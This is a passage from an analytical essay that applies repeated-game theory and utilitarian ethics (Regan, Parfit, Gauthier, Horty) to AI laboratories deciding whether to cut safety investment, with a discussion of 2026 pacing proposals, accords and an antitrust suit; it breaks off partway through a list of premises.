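Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The threat is credible because a laboratory that expects its rival to cut forever does best by cutting too.

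In any single year, cutting still yields 2 more than keeping, but the dominance argument no longer applies because A's choice this year affects what B does later.

Slow detection raises the threshold. If B takes k years to notice a cut, A can collect 5 in each of those years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. A laboratory then needs a δ of at least 0.71 if detection takes two years and 0.84 if it takes four.

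Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm also ends cooperation for good. If there is a 5% chance each year that one laboratory wrongly appears to have cut, this will happen after 20 years on average. The laboratories could instead retaliate for a fixed time and then return to keeping, but this milder threat deters only more patient laboratories. Two years of retaliation is enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three years if it is at least 0.54.

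In this game, laboratories retaliate by cutting safety investment, so every punishment harms the public as well as themselves. The laboratories would do better to retaliate in another way, such as by refusing to share research.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose both laboratories know that the race will last exactly ten years. In the tenth year there is no future cooperation to protect, so both cut. Nothing they do in the ninth year can change that, so they cut in the ninth year as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

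This can happen even when the end of the race is uncertain. Suppose both know that δ will be below 0.5 from the fifth year on. Retaliation will then be too weak to stop either from cutting in the fifth year, which removes the reason to keep in the fourth, and likewise in each earlier year. Two laboratories that agree on a forecast of when someone will win the race could therefore lose their reason to cooperate long before that date.

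Backward induction depends on each laboratory being sure how the other will reason. Suppose A thinks that, with probability z, B will keep until A cuts, even in the last year, and that B will otherwise always cut. A could cut throughout, or it could keep for as long as B does and cut only in the last year. With N years to go and no discounting, the second plan is better when z is above 1/N. In a ten-year race, z needs only to be above 10%. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt of this kind can support cooperation for most of a long game, even when both players are in fact self-interested. In experiments, people typically cooperate until near the end, and with practice they start defecting a little earlier.

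### Which of the many equilibria

When the future matters enough, both players keeping every year is an equilibrium, but so is both cutting every year. An equilibrium can also be unequal. For example, A might cut every third year while B always keeps, with permanent retaliation if either departs from the pattern. A would average 3.67 and B 1.67, and B would accept this if patient enough, because the alternative is an average of 1. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone is an equilibrium.

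Repetition therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each laboratory chooses between permanent retaliation and always cutting. Their average yearly payoffs, weighted by δ, are as follows.

| | B retaliates | B always cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A retaliates** | 3, 3 | 0.6, 1.8 |
| **A always cuts** | 1.8, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. A should start by keeping if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to do the same. In general, the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 67% when δ is 0.6 and 11% when it is 0.9. When δ is 0.5, A would have to be certain that B will keep. So meeting the familiar condition for cooperation only makes mutual keeping possible. Dal Bó and Fréchette reported in 2011 that people in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas often failed to cooperate even when cooperation was an equilibrium, and cooperated more when the future mattered more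 than that equilibrium required.

### Penalties and the chance of being caught

A regulator or a contract could impose a penalty F on any laboratory that cuts. Cutting then yields 5 − F against a rival that keeps and 1 − F against one that cuts, while keeping still yields 3 and −1. Any penalty above 2 makes keeping strictly dominant, so neither laboratory has to trust or predict the other.

If the regulator catches only a fraction d of the cuts, the expected penalty is dF, which has to exceed 2. A penalty of 4 is large enough if the regulator catches 60% of cuts but not if it catches 40%. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty has to be more than 20. A company may be unable to pay that much, and a government may be unwilling to impose it.

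Inspectors can also mistakenly penalise a laboratory that kept the agreement. If they do so with probability f, the condition becomes (d − f)F > 2. With d at 60% and f at 20%, the penalty has to exceed 5. If inspectors can't tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, d equals f, and no penalty is large enough.

Agreements often release each side from its obligations once the other has broken its own. Under such an agreement, a laboratory incurs a penalty only if it cuts while its rival keeps. A penalty of 3 produces the stag hunt in which cutting alone yields 2, so each laboratory still has to trust the other. An agreement that penalises cutting regardless of what the rival does removes the need for trust, but a laboratory that complies still gets −1 if its rival breaks the agreement and accepts the penalty.

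### Conditional promises and programs

A laboratory that cares only about its payoffs in the table can gain by committing to copy the other's choice. If A binds itself to copy B, B does best by keeping, and A's payoff rises from 1 to 3. The commitment has to be binding, because A would otherwise cut once B had kept. An unconditional commitment to keep would be a mistake, because B would cut and A would get −1.

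When both laboratories promise to keep if the other does, their promises are circular and don't determine whether both keep or both cut. A contract that takes effect only when both have signed avoids this. If both sign, both must keep and each gets 3. If either doesn't sign, both cut and each gets 1. A laboratory therefore does better by signing if the other signs and no worse if the other doesn't, so signing weakly dominates refusing.

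In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players could achieve something similar in a single round without a contract. Each player submits a computer program that chooses on its behalf and can read the other player's program. One such program is "If the other program is identical to this one, keep; otherwise, cut." If both laboratories submit it, both keep. If only one does, that laboratory cuts, so the other can't get more than 1. A laboratory that submits this program also never gets −1.

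Requiring identical text is fragile, since two programs that do the same thing but differ by one comma will both cut. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that keeps with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The chance of keeping without simulating stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. In the running example, a rival facing this program does better by keeping as long as ε is below a half.

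Choosing a program is a move in a different game, where submitting "always cut" isn't dominant because the choice of program affects what the other program does. Two laboratories that both submit "always cut" are still in equilibrium, so they also need to coordinate. Each also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. That might be feasible for automated trading agents, but a company's management has no source code to inspect.

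### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

People can often guess what kind of person they are dealing with. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier used this to argue that cooperating can be rational without enforcement. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate too, provided this leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated, and defects against everyone else.

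If everyone's disposition is visible, constrained maximisers get 3 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet straightforward maximisers, who get 1 whoever they meet. If dispositions are completely hidden, constrained maximisers have no advantage. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that their dispositions are partly visible.

To derive his condition, let r be the share of laboratories that are constrained maximisers, c the chance that two of them recognise each other and keep, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into keeping. In all other cases both cut. A constrained maximiser expects a payoff of 1 + 2rc − 2(1 − r)e, and a straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 4re. The constrained maximiser does better when c/e is above (1 + r)/r.

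| Share of constrained maximisers | c must be more than | If c is 80%, e must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 times e | 7% |
| 50% | 3 times e | 27% |
| 90% | 2.1 times e | 38% |

When cooperators are rare, they have to be very good at spotting impostors. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, the ratio must exceed 2, because a successful impostor gains 4 while two cooperators who recognise each other gain only 2 each. Laboratories also have a strong incentive to look more trustworthy than they are, which raises e.

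Suppose the condition holds, so that A has good reason to become a constrained maximiser. Gauthier concluded that keeping the agreement is then rational, because a rational disposition makes the acts that express it rational. Derek Parfit disagreed, using an example from Schelling in which a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him behave irrationally for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though his acts under its influence are still irrational.

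Gauthier later narrowed his claim, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This rules out carrying out a disastrous threat that has failed to deter anyone. It still favors keeping, since A gets 3 by honoring an agreement and would have got 1 without one. But A would get 5 by breaking the agreement, and the revised view doesn't explain why A should compare 3 with 1 when it can still choose 5. If A can't bring itself to cut, cutting isn't one of its options, and A is no longer playing the original game. If it can, Parfit's objection seems right, at least when A's choice won't affect how anyone treats it later. Functional decision theorists would side with Gauthier where the rival predicted A's choice by modeling A's reasoning. Gauthier's argument is a better case for becoming trustworthy than against the dominance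 argument.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". An Axios headline two days later, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), used the usual term for this situation. The statement didn't change any company's payoffs. It may have changed beliefs a little, since each company could see how many of its rivals' employees were worried, but employees don't set their companies' policies.

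In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

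Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators raise d, but if F is zero, so is the expected penalty. This objection is decisive if the laboratories are in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. In a stag hunt or a repeated game, however, evaluators could help without any penalty, by giving rivals a reason to trust the company or by letting them notice a cut sooner. Embedded evaluators therefore change beliefs without changing payoffs. As long as only Anthropic has them, the information flows only from Anthropic to its rivals.

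The other companies responded quickly, and the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Both events could change beliefs, but neither penalized cutting. In Charness's experiments, promises like these worked well in stag hunts and hardly at all in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

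Anthropic has since put off pretraining its next models, the first and longest stage of building them, by at least six weeks. It also stopped using any new frontier model for research on future models for 14 days after training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These delays don't change what a rival gains by cutting. In the original game, the rival should take the lead that Anthropic has given up. But the delays are better evidence than a promise, because they would set back a company that planned to race. A rival in a stag hunt could reasonably raise its estimate that Anthropic will keep.

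Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also thinks that a careful company can change its rivals' payoffs. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If caution brings in staff and customers, it raises the payoff from keeping, and in the running example a gain of more than 2 would make keeping dominant. Amodei calls these effects very strong but gives no measure of them. He concedes that they are strongest for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because rivals copy the racing along with the safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices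 inadequate.

The same essay by Amodei outlines a federal law that would change payoffs directly. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list its main parts, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next. The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted on its own, as one would expect of a company willing to go slower if its rivals must too. A blocked release could easily cost a laboratory more than it gained by cutting corners. The proposal has not yet changed any payoffs, however, since VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in early December.

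David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and small companies can't. A law might remove the incentive to cut and also protect the largest companies from competition, and the two-player table leaves out the companies that would lose. The plan also needs detail. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it. Until a law defines a violation, inspectors can't tell which laboratories comply, and (d − f) stays close to zero.

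Liability for harm is another kind of penalty. In the running example, a cut takes 4 from the rival, so a laboratory that had to pay for that damage would lose 2 by cutting. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

American antitrust law may penalise companies that agree to slow down. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the executives' public exchanges on September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which made subscriptions worth less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow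 waiver for some conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had replied that the companies needn't wait for one.

The suit changes payoffs by adding an expected cost to keeping by agreement. A laboratory that keeps on its own doesn't face this cost. Let L be each laboratory's expected damages when both keep under an agreement. In the stag hunt where cutting alone pays 2, an L above 1 lowers the payoff for mutual keeping below 2 and turns the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The suit may also affect beliefs by making companies reluctant to talk. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, so the suit threatens private agreements but leaves companies free to seek legislation.

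### Promises that depend on rivals

Laboratories also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable, and some of these include conditions about competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the ground that its contribution to the danger would be small if a rival had already gone ahead.

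That reasoning assumes that a second careless laboratory adds little to the danger from the first. If the dangers add up, as they do in the running example, it fails. The clauses also differ from a threat to retaliate, because OpenAI said only that it might lower its safeguards and promised to keep them more protective than its rival's. A rival tempted to cut its own safeguards would therefore have little to fear. The clauses don't change payoffs unless rivals expect the laboratory to use them and would suffer if it did. They do affect beliefs, because others learn from them that the laboratory's caution has limits.

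When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. A promise to match is a conditional commitment and, if binding, gives a rival a reason to maintain its own safety efforts. But Anthropic can rewrite its policy again, so rivals have only the company's reputation to rely on. If every laboratory promises only to match the others, they can all honor their promises whether they all maintain their safety efforts or all cut them.

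## What is right when all agents share one goal

Laws and contracts can change what a laboratory gains by cutting its safety investment. The laboratory's moral views can have the same effect, because an agent that cares equally about everyone ranks the outcomes differently. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative would have better consequences. Suppose both laboratories accept this view, and the value of an outcome is the sum of their payoffs.

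In the running example, the total is 6 if both keep, 4 if only one cuts, and 2 if both cut. By keeping instead of cutting, A raises the total from 4 to 6 if B keeps and from 2 to 4 if B cuts. Keeping is therefore right for A whatever B does, so there is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Adding payoffs makes sense only if they measure the same thing on the same scale, which the original game did not require. Suppose A's stakes were ten times as large as the table shows, so that its payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and −10. The laboratories would still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the total would be 33 if both kept, 49 if only A cut, −5 if only B cut, and 11 if both cut. An act utilitarian would then want A to cut and B to keep, whatever the other laboratory did.

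### When the total leaves a coordination problem

Suppose that safety work mostly fails unless both laboratories do it, so that a laboratory that keeps alone gets −4 instead of −1. For two laboratories that care only about their own payoffs, this is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. The totals are now 6 if both keep, 1 if only one cuts, and 2 if both cut. If B keeps, A should keep too. But if B cuts, A would lower the total by keeping, because it would lose more than B would gain.

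| Payoff for keeping alone | Cost of each cut to bystanders | Total if both keep | Total if one cuts | Total if both cut | Right act for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Keep |
| −3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Keep if B keeps, either if B cuts |
| −4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Do what B does |
| −4 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −2 | Keep |

The last row includes people outside the two laboratories. If each cut lowers their payoff by x, the total is 1 − x when one laboratory cuts and 2 − 2x when both do. When B cuts, A should keep if 1 − x > 2 − 2x, which means x > 1. Above that level, A should keep regardless of what B does.

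This works only if a second cut does further damage. If one careless laboratory is enough to cause all the harm to bystanders, then once a rival cuts, the total is 1 − x if the other laboratory doesn't cut and 2 − x if it does. Cutting is therefore still the right reply to a rival that cuts, however large x is.

In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, cutting is never dominant once each agent's payoff is replaced by the total. For it to be dominant, T + S would have to be above 2R and 2P above T + S, so P would have to be above R, but a Prisoner's Dilemma has R above P. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proves more generally that agents who all have the same goal can't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, however many there are. Suppose each had a dominant option, but some other combination of acts were better for their shared goal. If the agents switch one at a time from that better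 combination to their dominant options, no switch can make the outcome worse, because a dominant option is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the others do. The final outcome is therefore at least as good as the starting one, which contradicts the assumption.

Critics of act utilitarianism have often disagreed, and their standard example is people crossing a lawn. One person walking across does no noticeable damage and saves a little time, so each act utilitarian apparently ought to cross, and together they ruin the grass. Regan replies that the critics' assumptions are inconsistent. If an extra crossing never made any difference, then everyone crossing would make no difference either. At some point an extra crossing must do more harm than good, at least on average, so whether crossing is right depends on what others do.

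Act utilitarians could still ruin the lawn by taking the short cut across it. Once enough people have crossed to kill the grass, one more person does no harm by crossing. Each of them then acts rightly given what the others do, although they would all have preferred to keep the grass alive.

### Whiff and Poof

Regan illustrates the problem with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and must decide whether to push it, and neither can influence the other. The numbers show each outcome's value for the world as a whole.

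| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose two people each choose whether to push, and the outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both push, each acts rightly, because not pushing would have reduced the value to 0. If neither pushes, each also acts rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced the value to 0. Both people can therefore do what act utilitarianism requires and still end up with 6 when they could have had 10.

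Regan calls act utilitarianism "indeterminate" because, in some cases, everyone can satisfy it in more than one way, and the results differ in value. He doesn't mean that the theory is vague or hard to apply. It gives Whiff a definite instruction once we know what Poof does. But if we know only that both have followed their instructions, we can't work out what they did or how well things turned out.

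Following the theory never prevents the best result. If a combination of acts is the best possible, no single agent could improve on it by acting differently, so every agent is acting rightly. Everyone must therefore follow the theory to get the best result, but doing so does not guarantee it. The same is true of two laboratories that would each get −4 by keeping alone, since both act rightly whether both keep or both cut.

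### Attempts to remove the indeterminacy

Most people first think that Whiff and Poof should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational, well-meaning agents who understood the situation and each other would do so. Regan agrees that pushing is in some sense the obvious thing to do, but denies that act utilitarianism makes it so. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, Whiff produces the best available consequences by not pushing. This is true even if Whiff could reasonably have expected Poof to push, because act utilitarianism makes an act's rightness depend on its actual consequences.

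Another argument appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in the same situation, so they ought to do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan answers with a second symmetrical case.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 4 | 0 |

If Whiff and Poof had to act alike, it would be best for both to push. But when both push, neither acts rightly by act utilitarian standards, since either could have raised the value from 3 to 4 by not pushing. Both act rightly only if they act differently. J. J. C. Smart, another defender of act utilitarianism, suggested that in such cases each should randomise in whatever way would be best if both did it. Here each would push with 80% probability, for an average value of 3.2. But if Poof does this, Whiff can expect 3.2 whether he pushes or not, so act utilitarianism gives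 him no reason to randomise too.

Perhaps Whiff should treat Poof as equally likely to push or not. He can then expect 5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, and Poof can reason the same way. Regan objects that nothing in the example makes these the true probabilities, and that they lead to the best result only by accident. Suppose the outcome were worth 5, rather than 0, when only Whiff pushes. With even chances, Whiff would expect 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he would push. Poof would expect 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he wouldn't. The result would be 5, worse than if neither had pushed.

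A subtler argument assumes that Poof is certain to act rightly whatever Whiff does, so Whiff can count on Poof to match him and should push. But this assumption makes Poof's choice depend on Whiff's, which the example rules out. If we assumed the same about Whiff, each choice would depend on the other.

Even an agreement doesn't remove the indeterminacy. If Whiff and Poof promise each other to push and neither does, each has still done what was best given the other's act. A promise may well make both more likely to push, but that depends on how they respond to promises and doesn't follow from their both satisfying act utilitarianism.

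Peter Singer and others have proposed counting consequences differently, so that people who achieve something together share the credit equally. Suppose a project worth 50 units of good needs 60 people, 59 have joined, and anyone who stays out can do 1 unit of good elsewhere. The sixtieth person would get credit for only 50/60, or about 0.83, by joining, so under this proposal she should stay out, even though joining would do 50 units of good. Regan allows that a more complicated version might avoid the simpler cases of this kind, but sees little to recommend the approach. Sharing the credit wouldn't guarantee that people carry out worthwhile joint projects, and in some cases the best combination of acts would require somebody to act wrongly.

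### What a better theory would have to guarantee

Regan thinks utilitarians have been trying to accommodate two intuitions, and he defines a property to match each. In his terms, people satisfy a theory when they do what it requires, whether or not they are trying to.

A theory has PropAU if anyone who satisfies it produces the best consequences they can, given how others behave. It has PropCOP if, when everyone satisfies it, they produce the best consequences they can produce together. Act utilitarianism has PropAU, but the Whiff and Poof example shows that it lacks PropCOP. The rule "do your part in the pattern that would be best if everyone followed it" has PropCOP but lacks PropAU. If keeping alone yields −4 and B is going to cut, A would still keep under this rule, and the total would be 1. If A cut too, the total would be 2.

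Regan ultimately wants a theory to be adaptable. A theory is adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, produce the best consequences they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. Adaptability entails PropCOP because the group may include everyone, and it entails PropAU because each member of a group that is doing as well as possible must also be doing as well as possible given what the others do. It also covers groups of intermediate size. If one of three laboratories cuts, an adaptable theory guarantees that the other two, if they satisfy it, don't settle on the worse of two ways of matching each other.

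No theory of the usual kind, which Regan calls "exclusively act-oriented", can be adaptable. Whether people satisfy such a theory depends only on which act they perform, such as pushing or not pushing, and not on how they reach their decision. Suppose such a theory were adaptable, and suppose Poof doesn't push.

1. Whiff must be able to satisfy the theory somehow, since a theory can't require the impossible.
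2. An adaptable theory has PropAU, so Whiff can satisfy it only by doing what is best given that Poof doesn't push, which is not to push.
3. The theory concerns only acts, so Whiff satisfies it by not pushing, whatever his reasons.
4. By the same argument, Poof satisfies it by not pushing if Whiff doesn't push.
5. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, but they produce 6 when they could have produced 10. The theory isn't adaptable after all.

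The third step is the important one, because a theory could avoid the conclusion by requiring something more than the act. In Regan's deliberately silly example, the theory requires each person not to push if the other doesn't and, while not pushing, to think of a higher number than any the other is thinking of. Two people who don't push can't both do that, so they can't both satisfy the theory, but a serious theory needs a better extra requirement.

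### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's proposal is that each agent should co-operate "with whoever else is co-operating" to produce the best consequences possible, given the behaviour of those who aren't. In outline, a laboratory following this theory would take five steps:

1. Be willing to do its part in a joint effort.
2. Identify the other laboratories that are willing and able to do theirs.
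3. Find out what the remaining laboratories are doing or would do.
4. Work out the best combination of acts for the co-operators in those circumstances.
5. Do its own part in that combination.

If Whiff and Poof both satisfy this theory, each recognises the other as a co-operator and both push. If both are selfish and so neither pushes, neither has satisfied the theory, because neither was willing to co-operate. The theory resembles team reasoning, but it requires an agent to identify the members of the team correctly before acting as one of them.

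Identifying partners accurately is hard because a willing partner can still make a mistake. Suppose Poof is willing to co-operate but miscalculates and concludes that the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. Whiff correctly identifies Poof as willing and pushes, Poof doesn't, and the result is 0. So Whiff also has to check whether Poof has made a mistake, and Poof might make a mistake while checking on Whiff. In Regan's full procedure, the agent starts by treating everyone else as a possible partner, drops those who have gone wrong, works out a new plan for those who remain, and checks again. The agent acts only when all the remaining partners have also stopped checking.

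He proves that this procedure is adaptable and doesn't go on forever. The partners must all stop checking at the same time, whether after one round or several, and he acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain how they choose the same round. This gap is harmless in one respect, because they produce the best result they can whichever round they all stop at.

The theory has other drawbacks. Checking takes time and effort, which may outweigh the gain from better coordination. Someone might also react badly to the procedure itself, as in Regan's example of a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's department store if Whiff uses it. The definition of adaptability leaves such effects out because it counts only the consequences of the acts people choose. Regan can't avoid this by requiring only the act the procedure would have selected, whether or not people use it. If Whiff and Poof both selfishly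 failed to push, each would then comply, because the procedure would have selected not pushing for each, given that the other didn't push.

Regan concludes that no consequentialist theory can be perfect. A theory that concerns only acts can't be adaptable, and if a theory requires anything more, there could always be a telepath who punishes people for meeting that requirement. He thinks co-operative utilitarianism comes closest, because telepaths are rare and because people can use a simplified version that skips most of the checking.

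For a laboratory, the need for accurate beliefs is a more serious problem than telepaths. The theory specifies what A has to find out about B, but A still has to find it out, and anyone who mistakes a rival for a co-operator hasn't satisfied the theory and loses its guarantee. In some odd cases nobody could satisfy it, such as when Poof would become unwilling to co-operate if Whiff believed he was willing, and willing if Whiff believed he wasn't.

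### Acting rightly and acting on the evidence

Derek Parfit (1988) argues in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, that act utilitarians don't need Regan's new theory. He calls an act objectively right if the agent ought to do it given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what they have reason to believe.

Agents sometimes should choose an act that they know is objectively wrong. Suppose ten miners are trapped by rising water, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second saves all ten if they are in B and none if they are in A. Closing the third saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third, because closing either of the others would save only five on average. But they know this is objectively wrong,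 since one of the other gates would save all ten.

For an act utilitarian, Parfit says, the subjectively right act is the one with the greatest expected value. This standard should guide choices and determine blame. If p is the probability that Poof pushes, Whiff can expect 10p from pushing and 6(1 − p) from not pushing, so he should push if p is more than 37.5%. In the laboratories' case, let p be the probability that B keeps. If a laboratory that keeps alone gets −4, A can expect a total of 5p + 1 from keeping and 2 − p from cutting, so it should keep if p is more than 1/6. No probability would be high enough to justify keeping for a laboratory that cares only about its own payoff.

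On this view, Regan's objection affects only objective rightness, and Parfit doubts that it is a good objection even there. When A asks what it should do, B's act is part of the circumstances, so A does act rightly by cutting if B cuts. A utilitarian who wants to criticise the result can add that if both cut, they together act wrongly, because together they could have done better. A group can be strong when each of its members is weak, and similarly the pair can act wrongly when each agent acts rightly, because the pair has an alternative that neither agent has alone.

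Parfit pictures the outcomes as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher. Each agent alone can move only in straight lines, like a rook in chess, while the two together can also move diagonally, like a queen. If keeping alone yields −4, two laboratories that both cut are on a lower peak, and either would make the outcome worse by switching alone. If it yields −3, they are in a flat valley, where a laboratory loses nothing by keeping, so it should keep if there is any chance that its rival will.

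The added claim answers Regan's complaint that act utilitarianism gives no grounds for criticizing a pair that produces a worse outcome than it could have. But the claim doesn't help A decide, because A can't choose for the pair. Parfit accepts this. He thinks a practical theory needs to guide only individuals, because individuals make decisions and deserve blame.

### Whether the prediction is circular

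Parfit's advice depends on A's prediction about B. He says each agent can easily predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, and should therefore do the same. But if B is an act utilitarian too, B should aim for the best outcome only if it expects A to. So to work out what the theory requires of A, A seems to need to know already what it requires of B.

If the laboratories knew only that both were act utilitarians, their reasoning would be circular, like that of two Hi-Lo players who know only that both are rational. A could not infer from B's act utilitarianism alone that B would keep rather than cut.

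Parfit avoids the circularity by appealing to a fact outside the theory, that a uniquely best outcome is one of Schelling's focal points. Two egoists who both stood to gain from that outcome would find it just as easily, so the prediction doesn't presuppose any moral theory. Choosing the focal point doesn't always lead to the best result. In another of Parfit's examples, two rescuers must choose the same plan from three, which would save nine, ten and ten people. They should probably both choose the plan that saves nine, because no other plan saves the same number.

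The prediction is therefore an ordinary empirical one, and the evidence for it is good. Whiff and Poof are in a Hi-Lo game. If Poof were as likely to push as the Dutch students described earlier were to choose the better option, about 96%, Whiff could expect about 9.6 from pushing and 0.2 from not pushing.

Other evidence could point the opposite way. Parfit imagines that a credible joker has told each person that the other will choose the worse option. Each should then choose it too, and Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory. The same thing could happen without a joker. If every earlier pair of laboratories had cut, A might reasonably be 90% sure that B would cut. A would then expect a total of 1.5 from keeping and 1.9 from cutting. If B reasoned the same way, the two laboratories would end up with 2 instead of 6, even though they had exactly the same goal and each did what it should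 on its evidence.

So the indeterminacy isn't confined to objective rightness, contrary to Parfit's suggestion. Expected value gives A a definite answer once its evidence fixes a probability, but different evidence can lead the same two laboratories to either outcome. Parfit can fairly reply that ignoring the evidence would usually be worse. A laboratory that always aimed for the best joint outcome would do better after hearing the joker, but worse whenever its rival really was going to cut.

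### When the other choice is still open

Objective rightness raises a further difficulty if A and B choose at the same moment. Whether A's act is right is supposed to depend on what B does, but there may not yet be any fact about what B will do. The philosopher John Horty considers such cases in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), which represents the future as a branching tree, and gives two definitions of the right act.

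The first counts an act as right if no alternative weakly dominates it. The second, which Horty calls orthodox, counts an act as right on a branch if no alternative would have been better given what the others do on that branch.

When the totals are 6, 4 and 2, A should keep under both definitions. When they are 6, 1 and 2, the definitions conflict. Neither keeping nor cutting dominates, so under the first definition both are right for A, whatever B does. Under the second, keeping is right for A if B keeps and wrong if B cuts. If A keeps and B cuts, both have acted wrongly under the second definition, but neither has under the first.

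Each definition fits something people say. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and will crash unless exactly one of them swerves. If neither swerves, either driver can truly say afterwards, "I should have swerved," as the second definition implies. But neither made a mistake by driving on, given that they had no idea what the other would do when they had to choose.

Of the two definitions, only the dominance definition determines what is right for A before B's choice is settled, and in the coordination problem it permits either choice. That is too permissive if A has evidence about what B will do. If B is 99% likely to cut, the expected total is 1.05 if A keeps and 1.99 if A cuts, yet both choices are right under the dominance definition.

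## What is right when the others will not cooperate

Suppose laboratory B has cut its safety investment in every earlier race, and laboratory A is all but certain that B will cut again. If A cares only about its own payoff, this doesn't change its choice, because it would cut anyway. If A wants the highest total payoff, its choice depends on what a laboratory gets when it keeps its safety investment while its rival cuts. Keeping the investment raises the total from 2 to 4 if that payoff is −1, leaves the total at 2 if the payoff is −3, and lowers the total to 1 if the payoff is −4.

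People who go ahead in such a situation often say that someone else will do it if they don't. How good an excuse this is depends on which of the three cases they are in.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

The argument has four premises:

1. If A doesn't do this, someone else will do it instead.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if A had done it.
3. A, or someone A cares about, gains if A does it.
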